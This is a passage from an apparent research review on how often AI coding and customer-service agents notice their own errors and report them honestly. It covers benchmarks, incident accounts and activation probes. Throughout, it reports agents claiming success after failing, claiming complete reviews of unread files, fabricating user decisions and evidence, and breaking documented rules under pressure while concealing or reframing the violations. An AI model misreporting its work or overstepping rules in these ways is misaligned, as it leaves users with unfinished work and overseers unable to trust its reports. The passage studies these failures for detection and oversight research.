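Zhao and colleagues, who published the website run, found a similar but usually shorter delay between the mistake and its first visible sign in 1,184 failed command-line runs. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them for each run. The error that decided the outcome came at step 7 in the median run. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16, counting only the runs that showed one.

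Zhao and colleagues attribute the decisive error in 57.9% of the failed runs to information that the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with these signals, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counts responses in a successful run until the end, but in a failed run only before the point of no return, which came at about step 12 in the median run.

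In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. In 26%, it made up evidence of success, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that some agents recognised they could no longer finish the task. If so, they detected the failure but didn't disclose it.

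Mistakes are easier to see in hindsight than during a run. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening steps of each run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Although this model hadn't made the mistakes, it missed most of the unrecoverable runs, catching 18.2% when it was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, seeing the requirements raised the rate from 3% to 22%.

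Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that a list of distances was "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

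The agent that made the error, or the one coordinating it, flagged a problem in 17 of the 95 runs. No response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures are less secure than the others. One language model, Claude, did all the labelling, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a second annotator, human or model. They did compare Claude's labels for where the error began with existing human labels of the decisive step, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. Claude could also read each run to its end, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise. The sample included only failed runs, so it leaves out any run that an agent rescued by catching its mistake, and 17 in 95 is probably too low as a general detection rate.

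Wang and colleagues also searched 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A user would take such an answer for the agents' own conclusion.

### Failures that agents presented as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured what agents tell users when they fail. It used 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user and the database shows whether the agent did what the user asked. The agent failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted the closing messages of these runs by their wording, separating claims of success ("your refund has been processed") from admissions of failure. He checked 200 of the messages by hand, and the results matched the sorting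 by wording in 91.5% of cases.

The agent claimed success in roughly half of the failed airline and retail runs (Advani gives 45% to 48% in one place and 44% to 52% in another), but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could check the state of the service independently, and Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims. This is plausible, since a user who can see that a phone still has no signal will tell the agent, which gets no such feedback in the airline tasks. But telecom is the only domain of this kind, with 15 false claims among 442 failures, and Advani doesn't claim that checking caused the difference.

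An admission of failure is better evidence about detection than a false claim of success, since an agent must notice a problem before it can admit one. Agents admitted failure in 38% of the failed airline runs, 28% of the failed retail runs and 79% of the failed telecom runs. These are rough minimum detection rates, because Advani's patterns also count handing the customer to a human agent, or ending on a question such as "shall I proceed?", as an admission.

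GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen reasons at length before it answers, but according to Advani, it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. If so, it missed many of its failures, and more reasoning of that kind wouldn't help it catch them.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in apps for email, payments and music. The agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so there is no wording to interpret. Agents had recorded success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%). This rate was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

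### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and lost files after it misread a failed command. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a Mashable report, describes his request as a simple one to move some files. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July.

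Gupta published his account as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In its closing message, quoted by a reader in the Hacker News discussion, the agent wrote that the command to create the destination folder had "likely failed silently" and accused itself of "gross incompetence". WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) also traces the loss to a single failed command that the agent misinterpreted.

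The error resembles the failed `cd` in the website run. Gemini CLI eventually detected its mistake and reported it in specific, unsparing terms, but too late to prevent the damage. The word "likely" marks the explanation as the agent's inference, which Gupta would still have had to check. Missing files are hard to overlook, so either the agent or the user was bound to discover this failure, unlike most of the errors in *FeatureArc*.

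## Reports compared with the agent's own records

When an agent's final message contains a false statement, the agent may have lacked evidence against it or may have had that evidence and not used it. Researchers can tell which by checking the transcript up to that message. If nothing there contradicts the statement, the agent could have corrected it only by looking further. If something does, the statement is an overclaim, though this check alone can't show whether the agent missed the error or noticed it and didn't report it.

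### Files that the agent never opened

A transcript is most reliable as a record of the agent's own actions, because the harness logs every command. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) relies on this record in its benchmark, OverclaimBench, where agents review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and gave them no reason to hide anything.

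Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient test, agents left some file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared each brief and closing message with the list of untouched files. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774 runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and disclosed it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

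The 213 reports that did not mention scope are the weaker part of that figure, since a competent reviewer may search a large collection selectively and see no need to say so. But the prompt had asked about scope, so these reports left a question unanswered. Models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but did not mention scope in 54. Claude Opus 5 always addressed scope, but it claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the other 25. GPT-5.6 Luna disclosed the gap in 3 of 78.

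An unread file should be one of the easiest shortfalls for an agent to detect, because the agent only has to compare the folder's list of files with its own commands, which show the files it opened. An honest agent should therefore be able to disclose nearly every such gap, but agents disclosed the gap in only one in five incomplete reviews.

An agent's transcript shows which files it read but doesn't list the ones it missed, so an agent might honestly lose count among several hundred files. If miscounting were the main cause of false claims of a complete review, those claims should be most common when little is left unread. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent is unlikely to mistake a tenth of the text for all of it, so it seems more likely that many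 agents made the claim without checking their records at all. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues adjusted the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The length of the files is a less likely explanation, because they fit within the context window of every proprietary model. But in the tightest case they filled 76% of the window, so a long run on the proofs could still have lost earlier results to compaction.

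### Defects that the agent never read

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each collection and listed every line a reader would need to identify each one. When all the lines for a defect had appeared in the agent's tool results, the agent reported that defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise.

These defects are in other people's files, but missing one is a failure of the agent's own review, and the 1.8% shows how little the agent can then say about it. The published counts can also be used to estimate why agents missed defects. Agents reported about 50 of every 100 planted defects. Given the two rates above, they must have read the full evidence for about 60. So of the 50 defects they missed, they had read all the evidence for about 10 and only some or none of it for about 40. If they had caught every defect whose evidence they had fully read, they would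 have reported about 60. To report more than that, they would have had to read more.

| Agent's coverage and what it told the user | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

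Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because disclosure was most common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Their users knew that some defects might remain. Agents that claimed a complete review without touching every file gave their users no such warning, and they missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

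A list of unopened files would have pointed the user to many of the 40 unread defects, but not all, since an agent can open a file and skip most of it. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half the lines.

### Describing the expected text

The other 10 defects are harder to explain, because the agent had the evidence and still didn't report them. Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file from the proof review that contained the defect and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof, and its report restated the faulty step in its correct form, with the condition that the standard argument requires in place of the weaker one in the file. In a hypothetical equivalent, the file allows a number to be zero or more, the argument needs it to be more than zero, and the reviewer writes "since the number is positive" without mentioning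 the change. The restated argument is valid, so it contains no defect to report.

The same reports contained an error that anyone could check without mathematics. The model stated that every step was justified and that it had checked the argument line by line, but the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification beside it.

In these runs, the model was given the whole of a short file with no other material to compete with it, and Smyth and colleagues had already confirmed that a model reading the relevant files in isolation could report each planted defect. They suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page, though they present this only as an interpretation. Concealment fits less well, because a model that had seen the weaker condition and wanted to hide it would have no need to write out the stronger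 one. If their interpretation is right, the model's claim to have checked every line was false, but it did not know about the defect and so could not have reported it.

### Claims in real work reports

OverclaimBench covers only statements about which files an agent read. Agents in ordinary use make many other kinds of statement, and Tang and colleagues studied logged coding sessions in which developers encountered false ones. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit condition set by the developer, and it typically reported the condition as met despite visible evidence that it wasn't. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers corrected agents less often per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of the corrections. That growth is not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, so it may partly reflect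 the shift towards command-line agents, whose episodes involve misreporting more often (26.66% against 20.36% for editor agents).

It is hard to tell from these logs why an agent misreported. Tang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of the episodes they both labelled.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations of misreporting in conversations. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. For each claim, they compared the report with the request and with the commands and results in the work records. They could determine what was wrong with 339 claims, which they sorted into four overlapping categories.

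| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to a different place from the one where the user needed them. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items. There had been 6, and it had added 4. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, though no test had isolated it. |
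| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check had covered an older version. |

The agents' access to the truth varied. The agent with the to-do list needed only to add four and six. The one that reported a healthy fix had a result showing the older version. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It could see what it had tested but overstated what the test proved.

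One agent ran a tool that checks code for faults but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean" based on a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The filter would have removed any diagnostics, and a later check found a formatting error. Although the error never appeared in the transcript, the filter was visible there, so an honest agent could have reported that it had run the check but hadn't seen the full result.

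Often the agent could find the problem as soon as someone asked. In one session, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined that code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. But Yang and colleagues included only cases in which the agent eventually admitted its error, so their collection can't show how often an agent fails to recognise an error even when pressed.

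#### How common such claims are

To estimate how often agents make unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports, regardless of whether a user had complained. One of them annotated each report by comparing it with the earlier records, and another verified the annotations. The agent made at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

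A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle did not count as unfaithful.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. This figure is far smaller mainly because of how the study defined severe cases. A language-model judge marked a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if untested code went live. The judge was instructed not to treat a misread result as severe when the agent seemed to believe what it said. The three studies are not independent, because this one's data include SWE-chat, the public collection of command-line sessions that Yang and colleagues sampled and that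 supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data.

Those instructions usefully distinguish mistakes from inventions, since an agent can misread a result only if there was one. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent's reasoning recorded a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved a file of these decisions for other agents to follow. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent conceded that it had been "making up all the decisions". The study treats this as fabrication whether or not the agent knew at the time that it was inventing the answers. Nothing in the account suggests that it knew, and as with the blank screen in the website run, the agent read an empty result as the one it expected.

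### The same records, read by another model

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a second reader could find the unfaithful claims from the records alone. Their detector, FaithDetector, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the preceding part of the transcript, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records, using the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

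| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that roughly 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector found about 420 of them, compared with about 290 for the plain question.

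The detector had no information that the agent lacked when it wrote its report, so the agent's own record was enough to correct most of these claims without another test or a question to the user. This is partly because the annotators judged the claims against the same records and set aside those that the records couldn't settle. The 93.06% therefore means that a model with the right checklist will usually catch a false claim when the record shows that it is false, not that a careful reader could catch nearly all false statements.

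The result from the plain question may be more revealing, because GPT-6 Astra still missed two in five false claims even though it could search the whole record and knew to look for them. Finding them depended on knowing what to compare, such as the version a health check had covered and the version the report was about. An agent writing its own report isn't told what to compare. It may also judge its own work more leniently, and most of the agents in these sessions were older models than Astra, so Astra's score is a generous estimate of what they could have noticed. Yang and colleagues add that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checklist from other differences between the two procedures.

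One of FaithDetector's false alarms shows how unclear the standard can be. An agent installed some software packages and reported that the installation had created a certain file, which it normally does. The detector flagged the claim because the agent never checked for the file, but the annotators accepted it. By the same reasoning, they might have accepted the website agent's belief that a silent `cd` had worked, so a study of this kind will tend to miss claims that are wrong because a command failed silently.

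### Rules that the agent had written down

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated workplaces where they could complete a task in full only by breaking a rule. For instance, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another it appeared in an internal document. In some runs the software also pressed the agent to keep going, telling it to see the task through and reminding it up to six times if it stopped early. Lee and colleagues identified violations from the tools' logs, not from what the agents wrote.

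Twelve open models broke a documented rule in 1,016 of the runs with this pressure. In 98.3% of those, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting, so it had not overlooked the rule.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the final reports from 178 violations of documented rules and rules stated by the user. The totals below add up the published counts for each model.

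| What the agent reported | Runs |
|---|---|
| It had complied with the rule | 60 |
| The action, without calling it a violation | 49 |
| The violation, with a justification | 43 |
| The violation | 24 |
| Nothing about it | 2 |

Agents disclosed the violation in 67 of the 178 runs (38%). This is not a general disclosure rate, because the sample includes only tasks on which a model broke the rule under pressure but not without it, and at most ten such cases per model and version. Disclosure varied widely by model. Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed 9 of its 10 violations, and gpt-oss-120b disclosed 3 of its 20.

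The 49 reports that described the action are the most interesting for self-reporting. In one run, an agent on Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that was missing a signature. The payment tool had a special route for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. The agent noted in its reasoning that this was the route's purpose, used it anyway, and reported that it had paid by this method "as per the documentation". The user learns from the report how the grant was paid, but not that the documentation ruled out this method.

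Such a report is better than none, because a user who knows the procedure could work out the rest. It is less clear what the agent had recognised by then. It had read the condition, but it may have convinced itself that the exception applied and so reported what it took to be an ordinary payment. An agent can know what it did but no longer recognise it as a failure.

### Subagents and the developers' own audits

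Many harnesses let an agent hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other instances that work separately and send back a summary. The main agent may then pass on a claim that is contradicted only in a record it never saw. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if either the main agent or a subagent had read it, so in runs with subagents their record covers more than the main agent saw.

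A further experiment tested delegation directly in 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. Agents had to use subagents in half the runs and were not allowed to in the other half. Delegation improved the work, with agents touching an average of 97.3% of files instead of 86.9% and reporting 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while silence about the gap became much more common.

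Despite that rise, misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%, because delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The rise may have occurred partly because the reviews that stayed incomplete had smaller gaps, which are harder to notice. The main agent also probably did not know what its subagents had skipped, which would explain why it was silent more often.

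A main agent can also drop a subagent's qualification when it reports to the user. In the silent-audio case in Yang and colleagues' collection, a subagent had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the main agent told the user that the component carried no audio data at all.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as quoted by Smyth and colleagues. They also note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding traffic. The *GPT-5.6 system card* also reports that the model tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

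The developers' published rates can look far lower than OverclaimBench's. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI tested the model on real coding tasks from its employees, and the highest rate in its chart of misbehaviour was about 0.25% of tasks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's card, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, about 75%.

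The figures differ partly because they use different denominators. If an agent leaves 1 task in 100 incomplete and misreports 25% of those, it misreports only 0.25% of all its tasks. A developer measuring how often users are misled needs the lower figure, while a user who suspects that a job is unfinished needs the higher one. The tests also differ in difficulty, and Digital Applied's figures are second-hand, so the comparison is weak evidence.

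Anthropic also tests whether a model will assert claims it knows to be false. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does so more often than the company's recent models when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asks it to, provided it judges that the claims would do little harm. These falsehoods are deliberate, so the results don't measure how often the model misreports its work by mistake.

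### What a transcript can't show

A tool result in the transcript proves that text reached the model's input, but not that the model registered what the text implied. The clearest warning comes from the proof reviews, where the model was given a short file and described a different one. Even a model searching for contradictions misses many of them, as the plain question to GPT-6 Astra showed.

After compaction, the agent may also no longer have everything in the full transcript. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Some commands timed out after printing part of their output. The compaction summaries recorded that partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions treated the summaries as fact. The resulting report would count as an overclaim when compared with the complete record. Unfinished-Bench's harness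 also summarises long histories while keeping the original task, so an agent that wrote down a rule early in a run may no longer have had it when it reported.

The strongest evidence of what the agent had noticed is its written reasoning just before the false statement. If the agent wrote there that the tests failed and then reported that they passed, it noticed the failure and withheld it. Often the reasoning does not mention the error, and it remains unclear whether the agent noticed it.

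The studies therefore can't cleanly separate oversight from concealment in misreporting. OverclaimBench and Yang and colleagues' annotations count only claims that the record contradicts or fails to support, so they mostly leave out false reports caused by evidence the agent never received. Among the cases they count, better information would have helped few agents other than those relying on subagents or summaries. Most could have written a more accurate report by checking their own record first, and if an agent checks and still misreports, oversight is a much less plausible explanation.

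## Error signals inside the model that do not reach its words

Researchers often can't tell from a transcript whether an agent had any information about an error that it left out of its report. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine its activations. If these contain signs of error that never reach the text, agents might be able to report more of their mistakes than they do.

### How a probe works

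The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. To make one, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model solve 100 mathematics problems in writing and marked each attempt right or wrong by its final answer. They ran each attempt through the network again and recorded the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word). Each layer of the network gives its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the list into a probability that the attempt is wrong:

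p(wrong) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h values are the activations, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that wrong attempts get high probabilities and right attempts get low ones.

With so many weights and only 100 attempts, the formula can fit its training examples almost perfectly by chance, so it has to be judged on unseen problems. Yuan and colleagues split the 100 problems into five groups, tested the formula on each group after training it on the other four, and kept the layer with the highest average AUROC. They then tested some of the probes on 200 new problems.

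A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about its errors, but the model may not use that information. The probe was trained on attempts marked right or wrong to find which combination of activations goes with wrong answers. The model had no such training, and its later layers may not use that combination when computing the next word. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because researchers sometimes change a model's output by altering its activations even when no probe they tried could read the relevant information.

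### Confident wrong answers

On the 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong attempts and 4.87 on right ones. In 65% of the wrong attempts, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe rated the attempt as more likely wrong than right.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the visible text contained the same signal. A classifier that used only the words of the first reasoning step scored 0.59, while a probe on the activations at that step scored 0.79. The probe that scored 0.95 isn't comparable because it had the whole attempt. The text classifier only weighs which words occur and can't follow an argument, so a better method might have found more in the text.

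The results for all nine models are uneven:

| Model | AUROC across the 100 training problems | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (a reasoning model) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

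The researchers report only the first kind of score for the largest models, and it is somewhat inflated because they also used it to choose the best layer. The 1.5B model's score fell by 0.20 on new problems. Only the 3B model, the source of the headline figures, scored above 0.9 on them.

### Four failed attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to turn the signal into better answers, using the 3B and 7B Qwen models.

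The researchers first removed the error direction (the combination of activations that the probe reads) from the network as it generated text. Accuracy rose by 4 points at most, and at the strongest setting the 3B model's accuracy fell by 6 points.

Next, the model wrote several attempts at each problem, and the probe picked the one it scored as least likely to be wrong. With 12 attempts, the 3B model got 62% of problems right this way, compared with 56% when an attempt was picked at random and 75% when the most common answer was used. At least one of the 12 attempts was right on 88% of the problems.

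In the third test, asking the model to revise every answer lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the wrong answers, which required the answer key to identify, raised accuracy by 1 point.

Finally, they copied activations from a correct attempt into a new attempt at the same problem. A half-and-half blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. (Subtracting the error direction in this test raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%, but the published rates fit a sample of about 15 problems, so this could be two extra correct answers.)

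The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, and compares it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. A diagnostic signal would be enough for self-reporting, since an agent can report an error it can't repair. But the probe did little better than a random pick in the second test, which didn't require a causal signal. To choose the best of 12 finished attempts, it only had to tell right ones from wrong ones, and its AUROC of 0.95 suggested that it could.

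### A hard problem or a wrong step

A likely explanation is that the 0.95 comes largely from comparing attempts at different problems, where a probe can score well just by tracking difficulty, as an agent's stated confidence can. All 12 attempts in the selection test were at the same problem, so tracking difficulty couldn't help.

To check for this, Yuan and colleagues had four models make five attempts at each of 50 problems, then compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In three models, wrong attempts scored higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, these differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. In the reasoning model, right attempts scored higher, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

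Under the same bell-curve assumption, the drop in AUROC from 0.95 to about 0.67 would reduce the share of wrong attempts a probe catches from about 75% to about 15%, if the probe wrongly flags 5% of correct attempts in both cases.

Other work also suggests that much of what such probes read is something other than an error. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it had written anything. In open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right better than the model's stated confidence did. No error existed yet, so the probes can only have been reading something about the question or the model's grasp of it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), activations from before the answer predicted both human ratings of difficulty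 and the model's success.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a probe can mislead. If a test mixes easy questions about events before the model's training data ends with questions about later events, a probe could predict which answers are wrong just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to compare the probe with a baseline that predicts correctness from features of the question alone, such as its year, topic and length. A probe's accuracy is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats this baseline, and according to the paper, most studies omit this comparison.

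A probe's apparent success can shrink considerably when it is compared with predictors that don't use the model's activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683. Features of the question, combined with the probabilities the model gave its own words, reached 0.681 without activations. Adding activations improved that score by about 0.05. A signal remained in comparisons of right and wrong answers to the same question, but it tracked when each answer stated its result. In 78% of one set of pairs, the right answer stated its result later than the wrong one.

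### Corrupted context that the model doesn't mention

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty by comparing two versions of the same problem. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, in which the model's answers to earlier steps were already in the conversation. In the corrupted versions, one of those answers was wrong, such as one too high or ten times too large, and the later steps followed from it.

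Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without its reasoning mode. In every case, a probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Without reasoning mode, the models never expressed doubt in their text. When the prompt required a confidence score, they gave values at the extremes of the scale, and answers at both extremes were wrong about equally often.

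The same probe could not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. It had flagged nearly every corrupted trace, so its scores did little to distinguish the ones that would end in a wrong answer. The models also solved only 23–31% of even the clean problems, so there were few cases in which a planted error could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A user would want to know about a wrong intermediate number in any case, so the probe's ability to detect planted errors is more relevant to self-reporting.

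That result may depend less on the model's arithmetic than it seems to. One variant of the probe scored about 0.91 from just the average of the word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the network computes anything. Goel and colleagues attribute this score to words that come after the error and carry its effects, but a word's embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The probe was probably using which numbers and units appeared in the problem. The program drew its quantities from fixed sets, so corrupted values may have looked unusual. However, probes that had never seen a given type of error in training still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, which is evidence for a real error signal.

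Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm during the run, with three possible responses. "Reprompt" added an instruction to recheck. "Replace-prior" had the model redo the previous step and put the new answer in place of the old one. "Branch-and-pick" had it write four versions of the next step and kept the one that looked least like an error to the probe. On 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results by error type add up as follows:

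| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 |
| Replace-prior | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick corrected 4 wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, but each run took roughly ten times as much compute. After replace-prior, the probe flagged only 32–39% of traces, yet accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal the probe detects does not directly cause the wrong answers. The recheck instruction failed, which is discouraging for self-reports because it was the only intervention that asked the model to look for the error itself.

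### Right answers above uncorrected errors

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, models often recovered from a planted error without mentioning it. The researchers had GPT-5 write the start of a reasoning trace, ending in an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6, and had a reasoning model continue it. In one example, the model carries the error through its reasoning and gets an income of $20 from selling eggs. In its final answer, written after the reasoning ends, it adds 3 and 4 correctly and gets $18.

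On school-level word problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left an error in their reasoning uncorrected but still gave the right answer in 55–78% of runs. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of runs and silently in 20.1%.

The paper calls this a hidden ability to critique, but the models may simply have redone the sum. The researchers tried to rule this out by removing the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and in many cases the models recovered without mentioning the error. But the corrupted reasoning still contained the 3 and the 4, so a model could add them again without registering that the earlier total was wrong.

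The paper has evidence that something inside the model affects error detection. The researchers computed a "critique vector", the difference between the average activations on answers that silently recovered from an error and on ordinary correct answers. Adding this vector to the network helped the models find about 5 percentage points more of the errors in a benchmark of flawed mathematical solutions, and subtracting it made them worse. In one model, the words closest to the vector include "Wait" and "however", similar to the prompts that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's experiments. This counts against the view that error signals are only diagnostic, although the gains were small and adding the vector sometimes led a model to reject correct work.

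Silent recovery is rare when the errors are the model's own. Without planted slips, at most 1.9% of runs had wrong reasoning and a right answer. The published shares imply that, among runs with wrong reasoning, at most about one in nine ended in the right answer. The high recovery rates therefore seem specific to shallow slips that someone else inserted.

### Finding the step that failed

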